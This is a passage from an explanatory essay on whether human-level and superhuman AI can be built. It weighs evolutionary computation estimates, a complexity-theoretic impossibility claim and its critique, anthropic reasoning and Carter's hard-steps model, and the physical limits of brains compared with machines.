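Cotra's figure could also be much too low. It counts only the computation inside nervous systems, and critics have pointed out that an artificial animal also needs an environment. If a computer had to simulate it in detail, the total could rise by many orders of magnitude, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

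Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with anticipating the current AI boom but finds its headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. Most estimates of when artificial general intelligence will arrive now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. These earlier dates don't show that 10^41 FLOP was a bad estimate of evolution's computation, because AI has improved quickly without anyone trying to repeat that computation. For the same reason, the estimate is of little use in predicting how much computation other methods need.

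### What engineers could leave out

Anyone who reran evolution on computers could avoid a lot of waste. Computers run on electricity, so the simulation wouldn't need to evolve the chemistry that cells use to get energy from food, a process that may have taken up much of the history of life. Simulated animals also wouldn't need immune systems, whereas real animals have been evolving new defences for hundreds of millions of years against parasites that keep evolving ways around them.

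Evolution also keeps producing mutations even though they have killed every animal that ever had them. An engineer could write a program that recognised such mutations and stopped trying them. The program could also learn from similarities between mutations, so that when one failed, it could skip some similar ones.

Above all, evolution selected for intelligence only when it helped animals survive and reproduce. A more intelligent animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and in a very dangerous environment it may die before its intelligence is useful. Natural selection may then favour a less intelligent animal. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and set tests that gradually get harder. They can also notice when the population is stuck with a design that no small change improves, and encourage bigger changes.

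Shulman and Bostrom think such savings could plausibly remove many orders of magnitude from the computation needed, but they can't say whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. Those savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The first is still two billion times the computation used to train Grok 4. The last is hard to believe, because a single modern AI chip could do that much in about ten seconds. Until someone can narrow this range, we can't use the argument from evolutionary algorithms to determine whether computers will be fast enough soon.

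*Backpropagation*, the standard way of training neural networks, shows how much computation a search method can save. Suppose a network has a million adjustable numbers and you want to know how changing each one would affect its errors. Testing them one at a time would take a million runs of the network. Backpropagation works backwards through the network and finds all million effects with about as much computation as a few runs. Evolution has no equivalent. A change has to occur and then spread through differences in how many offspring its carriers have, which is the slowness that Turing hoped an experimenter could avoid.

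Backpropagation needs a precise measure of error. Language models get one from text by comparing their predictions with the actual next word. The people who wrote the text had evolved brains, so these models benefit from evolution's search as well as from backpropagation, which is faster. The compute used to train them therefore doesn't measure what it would take to produce intelligence without evolution's help.

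### The world evolution had for free

Evolution tested animals in the physical world, but a simulation of evolution has to compute the animals' environment. When a simulated fish turns, the simulation has to calculate how the water moves around it, at least accurately enough to distinguish good swimmers from bad ones. It also has to simulate the food, the predators and the other fish.

Engineers could avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment by putting the evolving programs into robots, but evolution would then be limited to the speed of the real world. According to Shulman and Bostrom, repeating important steps in evolution this way might take millions of years, and the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

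Shulman and Bostrom think it very unlikely that rerunning evolution would require a perfect copy of nature, down to the last molecule. If it did, the attempt would be hopeless. An artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning should be a better place to evolve it than a forest, where quick reflexes or sharp eyesight often help an animal more. AI programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as board games and symbolic mathematics.

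An artificial world probably doesn't have to copy nature exactly, but it can be too simple. If a program can get a perfect score with a trick that works only in that world, selection will favour the trick. A forest contains problems that nobody had to design, whereas the designer of an artificial world has to think of them or find a way for the world to generate them. One way is to have the programs compete with one another, since each improvement creates a new problem for the others.

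### Baum and the value of a long search

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum argues that people can think quickly because evolution did the slow work in advance. Over an enormous number of lives, it found a compact program that captures useful regularities in the world, and a child's learning starts from that program. If he is right, engineers who hope to skip the long search may be leaving out the main thing that made minds possible.

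Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Shulman and Bostrom report that he used this figure to argue that evolution can't have found its designs by brute force, meaning by trying every possible genome. The arithmetic supports his argument. Each letter of a genome can be one of four, so there are 4^66 possible genomes with 66 letters, or about 5 × 10^39. Even if 10^40 creatures each had a different genome, they could cover every possibility only up to a length of 66 letters, and the human genome is about 47 million times longer than that.

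So evolution must have built on partial successes, and Baum thinks it got better at doing so. He argues that some progress that matters for AI came before nervous systems, because genomes represent designs in a form that evolution can easily improve. For example, a mutation that lengthens both of an animal's front legs is more likely to help than one that lengthens only the left. If a genome is organised so that single mutations tend to change both legs, evolution needs fewer animals to find an improvement.

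Calculations that start with the first neurons, as both Cotra's and Shulman and Bostrom's do, leave out the earlier search that produced a well-organised genome. A genetic algorithm with a badly organised artificial genome might get nowhere even after 10^41 FLOP, so engineers would have to design a good one or run a search for one. Evolution's search could have been very large, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today.

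But unlike evolution, engineers start with mathematics, programming languages and working brains, which they can study instead of relying on search alone. Someone who copies a clock doesn't have to repeat the centuries of clockmaking that led to it. Baum's point still applies where it's hard to tell how the brain works. People recognise faces without knowing how they do it, and if the brain relies on many assumptions that people can't describe, engineers may have to find them through a long search of their own.

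### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that searching for a human-like AI by machine learning is hopeless. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will invent. They reason that if she fails even under these ideal conditions, real engineers have no chance.

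Her task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, has a precise definition. Each example in her data consists of a situation and something a person did in it. For a situation *s*, let *B_s* be the set of things that people might do, out of a finite set *B* of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

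The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. For example, if 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, the fraction is 5%.

The last term, ε(*n*), is how much better than chance the program has to be. It can be very small, and it can shrink as the size of the situations, *n*, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If that power is 2 and *n* is 1,000, the program has to beat chance by only one in a million. Dr Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

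Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this problem is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases. More exactly, they argue it is *NP-hard*. NP is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, suppose you have 100 objects and want to know whether some of them together weigh exactly 23 kilograms, to the last microgram. You can check any one selection by adding up the weights, but there are about 10^30 selections. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give you a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

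The proof starts from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which computer scientists already know to be hard. You get a supply of examples labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to find out which is true.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program consistently did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if the method kept failing to produce such a program, no perfect program would exist. The method would then quickly solve a problem that computer scientists think nobody can solve quickly, so if they are right, she can't have such a method.

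Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly make a computer program that thinks like a person, and that any AI system built in the near future is "at best" a decoy. They don't rule out that such a program could exist, or that thinking is a kind of computation.

### Whose behaviour is in the data?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof changes what it assumes about the data. He points out that Dr Ingenia's data is supposed to describe human behaviour, but the proof needs her method to work on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could come from any source as long as a computer can generate them reasonably quickly.

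Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. In chess, for example, a person will nearly always make a legal move. Photographs also have a lot of structure that random dots lack. A method could learn from data like this and still fail on examples designed to defeat it, such as the output of a *cryptographic hash function*, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result looks random.

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like AI" in it with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to recognise these pictures is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is bright or dark on average, which is trivial.

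NP-hardness describes a whole class of problems, some of which can be easy. If all 100 objects in the earlier example weigh one kilogram, it is obvious that any 23 of them will do. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known something similar. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

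They sometimes hint at this limit in their own presentations. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, summarised the theorem as the claim that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions. For instance, they designed the network that learned ImageNet to detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for scrambled data.

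One way to repair the proof would be to find hard cases within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, so the data might include calculations that nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. People can't keep many steps in their heads, so they often use pen and paper, and if the data includes what they write down, the calculation becomes much easier to learn. If the data leaves out their notes, the problem may be hard only because useful information is hidden. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret, random key, but that has little to do with whether a machine could be as intelligent as that person.

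Guerzhoy doesn't claim to prove that engineers can learn human behaviour from data. The problem might still be intractable, and people may never find the right assumptions to build into a learning method. But he seems to be right that the theorem doesn't prove the problem intractable. Completing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

### Evolution as a counterexample

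The fact that evolution produced human brains doesn't quite refute van Rooij and colleagues' intractability argument. Dr Ingenia has to match a particular target, the behaviour in her data, while evolution had no target and could keep whatever survived. Evolution's success therefore doesn't show that matching a target chosen in advance is tractable.

Engineers don't have to hit Dr Ingenia's target either, because human-level AI only has to do things as well as people do. If a chess program won every game with moves no person would consider, it would be a poor imitation of a human player but no worse at chess.

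Van Rooij and colleagues stress that developers make AI systems in hours, months or years, not over millennia or eons. Evolution had eons, but that gives it little advantage over engineers if a problem is hard because the work doubles with every extra binary digit. A billion is about 2^30, so a search that lasts a billion years can handle only about 30 more digits than one that lasts a year. Trying many designs at once wouldn't have helped much either, as Baum's calculation shows.

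If finding a mind were as hard as the worst case, we would expect evolution to have failed. It succeeded, so either the search was much easier than that, because small improvements kept leading to larger ones, or life on Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

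## How our own existence biases the evidence from evolution

We can't tell from the evolution of human intelligence on Earth whether evolution found it easily or by luck, because we wouldn't be here to ask if it hadn't. Similarly, everyone at a party for lottery winners has a winning ticket, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million, so the guests can't work out the odds by comparing tickets.

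This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only places with observers are observed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with an extreme case, in which only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Every evolved civilisation would still find that evolution had produced it, and its scientists could probably list many lucky events in their planet's past. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives such a list for Earth, including a moon that stabilises the planet and a giant neighbouring planet that deflects comets, and notes that every intelligent species would have similar coincidences in its past.

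The bias affects only what observers need in order to exist. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it here. Its existence is therefore good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because we were bound to find it on our own planet.

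### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Suppose the universe has a billion planets with life, and you are considering two hypotheses. Under the easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 of these planets, so 100 million have intelligent observers. Under the hard hypothesis, it evolves on 1 in a million, so 1,000 do. You initially think the hypotheses are equally likely, and then take into account that you exist and that intelligence evolved on your planet.

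Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your *reference class*, the group you count yourself among. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent observers, then 100% of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether the easy or the hard hypothesis is true. This observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even.

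Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. If every inhabited planet has about the same number of observers, there are 100,000 times as many observers on the easy hypothesis as on the hard one. The odds therefore shift from even to 100,000:1 in favour of the easy hypothesis.

SSA's main weakness is that its answers depend on the reference class, which it doesn't specify. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, each in a numbered room, and you find that you are in room 7. If the reference class is everyone who exists, you should think a total of ten people is 100 times as likely as a thousand, because only 1% of a thousand people would be in the first ten rooms. If the reference class is only people in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even. SSA also leads to the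 *doomsday argument* that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think, because a random human is unlikely to be among the very first to live.

Shulman supports SIA by imagining a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely than heads. The comparison is imperfect, because you would have existed even if the show hadn't called you, whereas you could never have observed your own nonexistence.

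SIA's drawback is that it can overwhelm almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that scientific evidence favours their 1 in 10^1000 scenario by a trillion trillion to one. Someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the scenario is false. And if they think there is any chance that infinitely many observers like them exist, they have to become certain of it. SIA can also make them confident that they live in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could greatly outnumber all others.

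SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, so it doesn't necessarily favour those on which intelligence evolves most easily. We see a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, in a galaxy with no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but perhaps fewer like ours. Shulman and Bostrom still conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Anyone who distrusts using SIA to settle a question about biology needs evidence that also counts under SSA.

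### Octopuses, crows and elephants

*Convergent evolution*, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, provides such evidence. We were bound to find that our own ancestors had evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but we could have existed even if crows had never become clever. If many guests at the lottery winners' party had also won a raffle that they didn't need to win to get in, that would suggest the raffle was easy to win.

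The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, and earthworms are descended from it too. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, and they can remember things, signal to one another visually and use tools. The line that led to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem about as intelligent as the non-human great apes.

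So complex learning, memory and tool use evolved several times from a very simple starting point. This is evidence that evolving any of them from a worm doesn't take extraordinary luck. It also raises the probability that intelligence in general is not hard to evolve, since it rules out some of the possible obstacles.

Recent work on bird brains strengthens this evidence. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in neat layers. Birds don't have these layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), neuroanatomists a century ago concluded from this that much of birds' behaviour was reflexive. In February 2025, *Science* published several studies of how the *pallium*, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex in mammals, develops in different animals.

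Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, used gene activity in developing neurons to show that birds, reptiles and mammals form their circuits in different sequences. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active, develop in much the same way in all three groups, but most excitatory neurons, which make others more active, have diverged. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), which compares the cells of chickens, mice and reptiles, also found that birds share most of their inhibitory types with mice and reptiles.

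These studies make it harder for a sceptic to argue that a single lucky accident 300 million years ago produced a circuit that crows and apes both inherited. The sceptic now has to argue that the lucky step was something both groups kept, such as their inhibitory neurons. Quanta Magazine reports that birds and mammals probably inherited some of what they use from their common ancestor. The researchers studied how circuits form, which doesn't tell us whether a crow and an ape solve problems in the same way.

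### What clever animals can't rule out

All these animals have neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. If the first neurons required extraordinary luck, octopuses, crows and people all benefited from the same luck. The common ancestor might also have had some inconspicuous feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

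Another possibility is that crows and octopuses are clever in a way that can't lead to human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player, but making one bigger doesn't enable it to do science. A crow's abilities are much broader than a chess program's, but natural selection might still be unable to extend them very far.

The last step to human level might also have been the hard one, but the absence of other animals at that level is only weak evidence for this. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought intelligence improbable because only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it. But the first species to reach human level will probably be alone whether the step is easy or hard. Humans spread over the planet in a tiny fraction of the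 time that evolution usually takes, and they have driven many other species to extinction. Even if crows could have reached human level in another 20 million years, they probably won't now that humans are here.

The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how a hard last step might have worked. It divides human intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which was too complex for evolution to find except by incredible luck. In its account, our chimp-like ancestors had a crude substitute for the hard part, and when the real one appeared by chance, natural selection quickly adapted everything else to it. A commenter objects that chimpanzees already show self-awareness and problem solving, which suggests that any hard step came earlier. The post doesn't establish that a hard part exists, but its account is consistent with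 what we know about crows.

### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution is evidence that doesn't depend on other animals. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth with how long Earth stays habitable. There is no obvious reason for these times to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other mostly on the Sun. Yet people appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another 1.1 billion years.

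If intelligence typically took far less time than that to evolve, we would expect it to have appeared much earlier. If it typically took far more, it would not evolve in time on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would often appear late in the time available. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is rare and that our ancestors had passed through one or more *hard steps*.

A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable period. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, uses the analogy of throwing two sixes in a row with dice, which is easy if you have hundreds of throws but hard if you have only a dozen.

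If a hard step has the same small chance of happening every year, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*. The chance that *n* such steps have all happened by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*, even if they have to happen in order. For example, doubling the time makes a planet 2^5, or 32, times as likely to complete five hard steps.

Among planets that complete all *n* steps before a deadline *T*, the fraction that finish by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*, and on average they finish with *T*/(*n* + 1) left. For Earth, *T* is 4.5 + 1.1 = 5.6 billion years.

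| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | a little over 21% | 700 million years |
| 20 | 1.3% | 270 million years |
| 100 | about 1 in 3 billion | 55 million years |

The table shows why there can't have been many hard steps. If intelligence required a hundred of them, it would almost certainly evolve just before its planet became uninhabitable, whereas Earth has about a fifth of its habitable time left. Watson's (2008) best guess is four hard steps. Carter originally estimated one or two, because he thought Earth had about five billion years left. In 2007 he raised his estimate to five, or six if life began on Mars.

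The model limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the three hardest take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. In Hanson's example of a success, the three slowest locks took about 15, 17 and 19 minutes, since they all had to open within the hour. You can't tell from these times which lock was the hardest. Even if one of them normally took a million years, its average time in successful attempts would still be about 15 minutes.

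Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) to estimate how long each typically takes. They also found that the dates were compatible with the transitions however improbable they assumed them to be. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But they assumed that a huge range of waiting times was equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, and they acknowledge that choosing the ends of that range is also an assumption. Because the dates do little to narrow the upper part of the range, the "many orders of magnitude" depends heavily on the range they chose.

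The model also implies that the evolution of people from chimpanzee-like apes could have included one hard step, but probably not two. If there were seven hard steps in total and the last has only just happened, the other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%.

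The same formula makes our own planet look odd, though. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce intelligence. Small, dim stars burn for much longer than the Sun and are far more common, so if their planets can support life, we should expect to find ourselves on one of them, much later in the history of the universe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets around the smallest stars are uninhabitable. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) suggests instead that expanding alien civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent civilisations like ours from evolving, so we could only have appeared early. Both explanations are speculative, but Carter's model needs some such explanation to apply to other stars as well as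 to Earth.

### Perhaps there were no hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) that there were no hard steps. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason why an easy process should have been so delayed. Mills and colleagues, who include geobiologists, think Earth itself explains the delay, because people couldn't have lived on it for most of its history.

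Their main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere didn't reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived in it for only about 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need oxygen too, though much less of it. On this view, each major transition happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

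Supporters of hard steps often point out that the main candidates, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first organisms to make a transition may have taken all the available space and resources, which kept others from repeating it. They may also have changed the environment so much that the transition couldn't happen again. Or the transition may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving.

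An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence of a repeated transition could disappear. The ancestors of plants and many algae became able to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium. Biologists widely thought this had happened only once, until they discovered that *Paulinella*'s ancestors had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

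Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. He had already considered oxygen in 2007 and argued that because living things produced it, a long wait for oxygen could itself be a wait for a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, high oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They admit that nobody knows whether oxygen rose unusually quickly or slowly on Earth compared with other planets.

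Hanson responded in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?* He grants that any of the known transitions might have been waiting for the right conditions, but he says Mills and colleagues leave several facts unexplained. The transitions are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the time Earth has left is about as long as the typical gap between them. Hard steps would explain both, and he thinks the match would be a remarkable coincidence without them. He also thinks the empty sky shows that something between dead matter and a civilisation visible from far away must be extremely improbable.

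The spacing is weaker evidence than it sounds. Randomly timed hard steps would have equal gaps on average, but the individual gaps would usually vary a lot. The average gap between Mills and colleagues' five candidates is 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, which is more even than you'd expect from the model. People also chose these candidates from a long list of events, and a different choice could give different gaps. As for the empty sky, Mills and colleagues say most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by it, because they have searched so little of the sky. The improbable step could also come after human-level intelligence, for example if travel between stars is impractical.

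Both views may be partly right, with low oxygen causing some of the delay before people evolved and unlikely steps causing the rest. Suppose people could only have evolved between 400 million years ago, when oxygen became high enough, and 1.1 billion years from now. They then appeared 400 million years into a period of 1.5 billion years. If this period included one hard step, about 27% of the planets that completed it in time would have done so this early. If it included three, only about 2% would have. So if oxygen was the main cause of the delay, there were probably few hard steps between early fish and people.

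### Which hard steps matter to an engineer

The first living cell may have required a chemical accident that happens on one planet in a trillion, but engineers don't need cells to build AI. Sex, photosynthesis and an oxygen-rich atmosphere may also have been unlikely to arise, and AI doesn't require them either. If all the hard steps in the evolution of intelligence were ones that engineers can skip, intelligent life could be extremely rare without human-level AI being any harder to build.

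A hard step in the evolution of nervous systems could matter much more. If the first neurons arose by extraordinary luck, they might do something that the simple units in today's artificial networks don't. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons have been impressively accurate, but say they might still have subtle flaws that matter. Engineers could look for what the models miss by studying animals, since Shulman points out that their nervous systems are easier to dissect than ours.

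Evolving human-level intelligence could require luck that the timing of evolution wouldn't reveal. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that only one design in a million can grow into a human-level brain, and the first design to appear prevents any others from evolving. Most planets would get stuck with animals of limited intelligence. On the few others, human-level intelligence would evolve on an ordinary schedule, so we couldn't detect the problem using Carter's model. Hanson calls this a "try-once" step. Engineers could also get stuck with a limited design, but they can start again with a different one.

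If the hard step came last, it may have been language. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention the theory that human language depends on an ability to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases without limit, which might have required a rare combination of genetic changes. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also treats symbolic language as a bottleneck, along with the genetic code. Language models can already handle phrases built this way, so a step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers who can train models on human text.

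*Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that if the hard part of human intelligence is as complex as the post supposes, engineers have no realistic chance of finding a replacement from scratch. They would have to copy that part from the human brain, by modifying a brain or emulating the part they need, and could then improve only the easy part.

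## From human level to above it

No known brain exceeds the best human brains at virtually every cognitive task, so nobody can point to one as proof that superhuman AI is possible. Machines beat people at individual tasks such as chess, but step 5 needs a general argument that human level is not a limit.

The human brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that anything higher is. To judge whether AI could go higher, you would have to know what limits brains and whether the same limits apply to machines. Similarly, Javier Sotomayor's 1993 high jump proves that 2.45 metres is possible, but to judge whether a machine with springs could clear 3 metres, you would have to know what stops human jumpers from going higher and whether it would also stop the machine.

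### Faster, more numerous or better

A faster crossword solver finishes sooner, and twenty solvers can do twenty crosswords at once, but if none of them can solve a particular clue, you need a better solver.

Chalmers doesn't count a system as more intelligent if it only becomes faster. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

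Speed affects whether a machine is superhuman, because many tasks have deadlines. A machine with a good doctor's knowledge and a thousand times the speed would outperform every doctor at diagnosing a patient with ten minutes to live.

A machine that thought 1,000 times as fast as a human would do a year's thinking (8,766 hours) in less than nine hours. Its speed would not shorten physical processes, though. If it needed to see how a bacterial culture grew over two days, it would still have to wait two days, long enough for it to do nearly five and a half years' thinking.

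### What holds a brain back

Some of the limits on human brains have little to do with intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, though this limits adult brain size only loosely, because the brain more than triples in weight after birth. An adult's brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, despite being only about 2% of its weight, and our ancestors had to find the food to supply that energy every day. A machine can run on mains electricity and be large enough to fill a warehouse.

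Neurons are also slow. Jacob Cannell writes in *Brain Efficiency* that they fire at most around 1,000 times a second and that nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Chips run at about a billion cycles a second, and signals in their wires travel at roughly half the speed of light. By both measures, chips are about a million times faster.

A neuron does more work each time it fires than a circuit on a chip does in one cycle, so a chip's faster clock doesn't mean it can think a million times faster. When a neuron fires, its signal reaches thousands of synapses, and each of them does something like a multiplication, while one circuit on a chip might do a single multiplication per cycle. By Carlsmith's central estimate, Nvidia's H100 does only about as much computation as one brain, despite its much faster clock.

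Memory is another obstacle. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip from 2021 could do the calculations for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which together could run 1,000 copies of it at once, so hardware like this is better suited to running many minds than one very fast one.

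He also considers a faster computer built like a brain, with parts that both store information and calculate, as synapses do. Running it a thousand times faster than a brain would take about 10 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric shower. It would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and use about 88 kilowatt-hours, the same as a brain uses in a year at his figure of 10 watts. Nobody has built such a computer, so the calculation shows at most that energy wouldn't prevent one.

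A bigger brain isn't necessarily a better one. By Cannell's figures, elephants have about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as people, though they have fewer in the neocortex. Long-finned pilot whales have nearly twice as many neurons in the neocortex as people do. Removing the limits on a brain's size would therefore help only if something useful filled the extra space.

### Ten bits a second

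Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second. A memory champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards, about 226 bits of information, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The other activities they list range from about 5 bits per second for memorising ones and zeros to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

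The light-sensitive cells used for colour vision in a single eye can take in more than a billion bits per second, so people use only a tiny fraction of what reaches their senses. They also seem to pursue only one train of thought at a time. At a party, you can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest a possible reason: the first brains evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place at a time. If so, a machine needn't have the same limit. But they don't know how the brain restricts itself to one train of thought, and the restriction might turn out to be useful.

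These rates describe behaviour, not the amount of thought behind it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they measure how much uncertainty a person eliminates per second about the outcome of a task. Choosing one of about thirty legal chess moves conveys only about 5 bits, even if the player thinks for twenty minutes. A machine that produces thousands of bits per second is therefore not necessarily superintelligent, since an office printer can do the same.

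At this low rate, though, even someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A typical American home downloads about 262 million bits per second (New York Times, 2024), so 4 gigabytes would take about two minutes. Cannell instead counts everything that reaches the senses, after compression, and estimates about 10^15 bits for a lifetime. Downloading that would take 44 days, still far less time than a child takes to grow up.

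Machines' clearest advantage over people is that their skills can be copied. Every new surgeon has to go through medical school, even if her mother was a surgeon. An AI model's skills are stored as numbers, which another computer can download. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of these numbers. If each takes one byte, a home connection running at 250 megabits per second could download the whole model in about fourteen hours. A computer can also keep an exact record of what it has read, whereas people forget.

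The copies would still need chips and electricity. A comment quoted in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* supposes that each AI needs 20 kilowatts. The world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million of them, fewer than the population of the United States.

### The least energy a thought could take

Physics sets a minimum price for erasing information. Suppose a computer adds 2 and 5, stores the 7 and deletes the original numbers. Nobody can now tell from the 7 whether it came from 2 + 5 or 3 + 4. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

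*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *E* is the energy needed to erase one bit, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this *Landauer limit* is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

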